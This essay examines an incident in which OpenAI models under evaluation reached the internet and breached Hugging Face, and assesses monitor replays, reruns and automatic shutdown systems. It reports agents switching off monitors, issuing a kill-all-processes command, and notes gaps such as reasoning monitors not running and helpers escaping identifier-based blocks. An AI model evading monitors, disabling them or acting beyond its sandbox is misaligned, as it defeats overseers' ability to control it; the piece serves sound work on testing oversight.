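The Next Web concludes that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were reaching the internet. OpenAI says more narrowly that one team had noticed, but the people in charge of the later response hadn't understood what it meant. This distinction doesn't change the response time, because a response can't start until the people in charge of it have the information they need. OpenAI's technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, says they "should have".

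Planted records could have exposed the main gap, which was that the monitors that read a model's reasoning were not running on these evaluations. An ambiguous drill might have revealed the uncertainty behind the June decision. The on-call staff had a difficult alert to judge, because normal behavior in a hacking evaluation looks like hacking. The same alert from an accounting agent would have been much easier to judge.

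### What a replay can show

In a *replay*, an operator tests a new monitor on an old incident, which can provide useful evidence about detection. OpenAI, for example, claims that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

There is reason to discount the claim somewhat. When OpenAI reviewed past training and evaluation runs, it used what it had learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour. It doesn't say whether the monitor behind the claim had the same improvements. If it did, the monitor was tested on behaviour it had already been improved to catch, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would perform in the next incident, which will probably look different.

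The claim also depends on the monitor running, but the October cases show that an agent can switch a monitor off. Replaying one incident doesn't show how many false alarms the same settings would produce in ordinary work, so it can't show how long the alert would wait in a queue.

Above all, a replay does not include the people who decide whether to act on an alert. On 27 June, staff received a real alert, investigated it and let the evaluation continue. If the new monitor had paged them on 9 July and they had reached the same conclusion, the break-in would have gone ahead.

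Replaying a record also differs from running the model again, because a record never changes. Every monitor can read the same text, but the agent in it can't react to a warning or a stop. In July, OpenAI instead reran its long-running model with new safeguards in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved before. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI adds in a footnote that the model may not repeat the same misbehaviour every time. If it behaves well in a rerun, the safeguards have nothing to catch.

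OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases. Even if the safeguards had caught ten out of ten, the true detection rate could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. A severity rating should reflect what the action could have done, but one of the "low-severity" misses was the command to kill every process, which failed only because it timed out.

An operator can learn more from replaying an old incident by running it as an unannounced drill. Testers feed the incident into a decoy job's live log at its original speed and at a random hour, then measure the time until the job's last working key stops working. This time includes the alert, the staff's judgement and the shutdown, all of which an offline replay leaves out.

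### Automatic shutdown

In August, OpenAI said it was building towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with milder responses for less serious ones. Its technical report also describes work on two intermediate steps. One would end an evaluation if the people paged don't respond quickly. The other would let responders halt all evaluations of a certain type at once, or all those using a certain kind of agent.

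OpenAI repeated the plan in a letter to two members of Congress on 2 September. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that the process still depended on people at that point. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI did not include the hack log the lawmakers had requested. Without the log, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own timeline for the response times.

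NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that later that month, the run that reached an outside chatbot failed to stop automatically, which left staff unsure whether to end it. They may have assumed that the system had classified the run as harmless. A failed automatic stop can therefore make the human response slower than having no automatic stop.

Since November, OpenAI's monitors have been able to send a stop order directly to Control Room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* explains that the system may stop a job depending on the details and severity of the problem, and no person is involved in those stops.

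That makes testing much easier, because an operator can stage hundreds of stops overnight without paging anyone. But several things that a person used to handle then need checking.

The most important figure is the detection rate at the threshold for an automatic stop. A monitor might detect 95% of thefts but rate only 60% of all thefts as severe enough to trigger the stop. The 35% that it detects but rates as less severe would still go to a person, so the operator can't use the automatic response time for them.

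False stops also matter more than false alerts, because a person can dismiss an alert in a few minutes, but an automatic stop interrupts the work before anyone reviews it. With 2,000 jobs a day, a false-stop rate of 1% would halt 20 jobs daily. Researchers would soon ask for a higher threshold, which would need its own detection test.

The order also has to reach everything the agent has started. Control Room blocks requests by job identifier, so testers should check what happens when a decoy agent starts a helper under a different identifier. Tests of Control Room don't cover OpenAI's systems for outside customers, which Raj notes have their own means of taking models down.

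Finally, someone must find out quickly when an automatic stop fails. The system could page a person if it hasn't confirmed within, say, 60 seconds that the job has ended. The alert should say that a stop was due and did not happen, so that nobody thinks the agent was deliberately allowed to continue. The operator can test this by blocking the stop order to a decoy job and timing how long the person takes to end it by hand.
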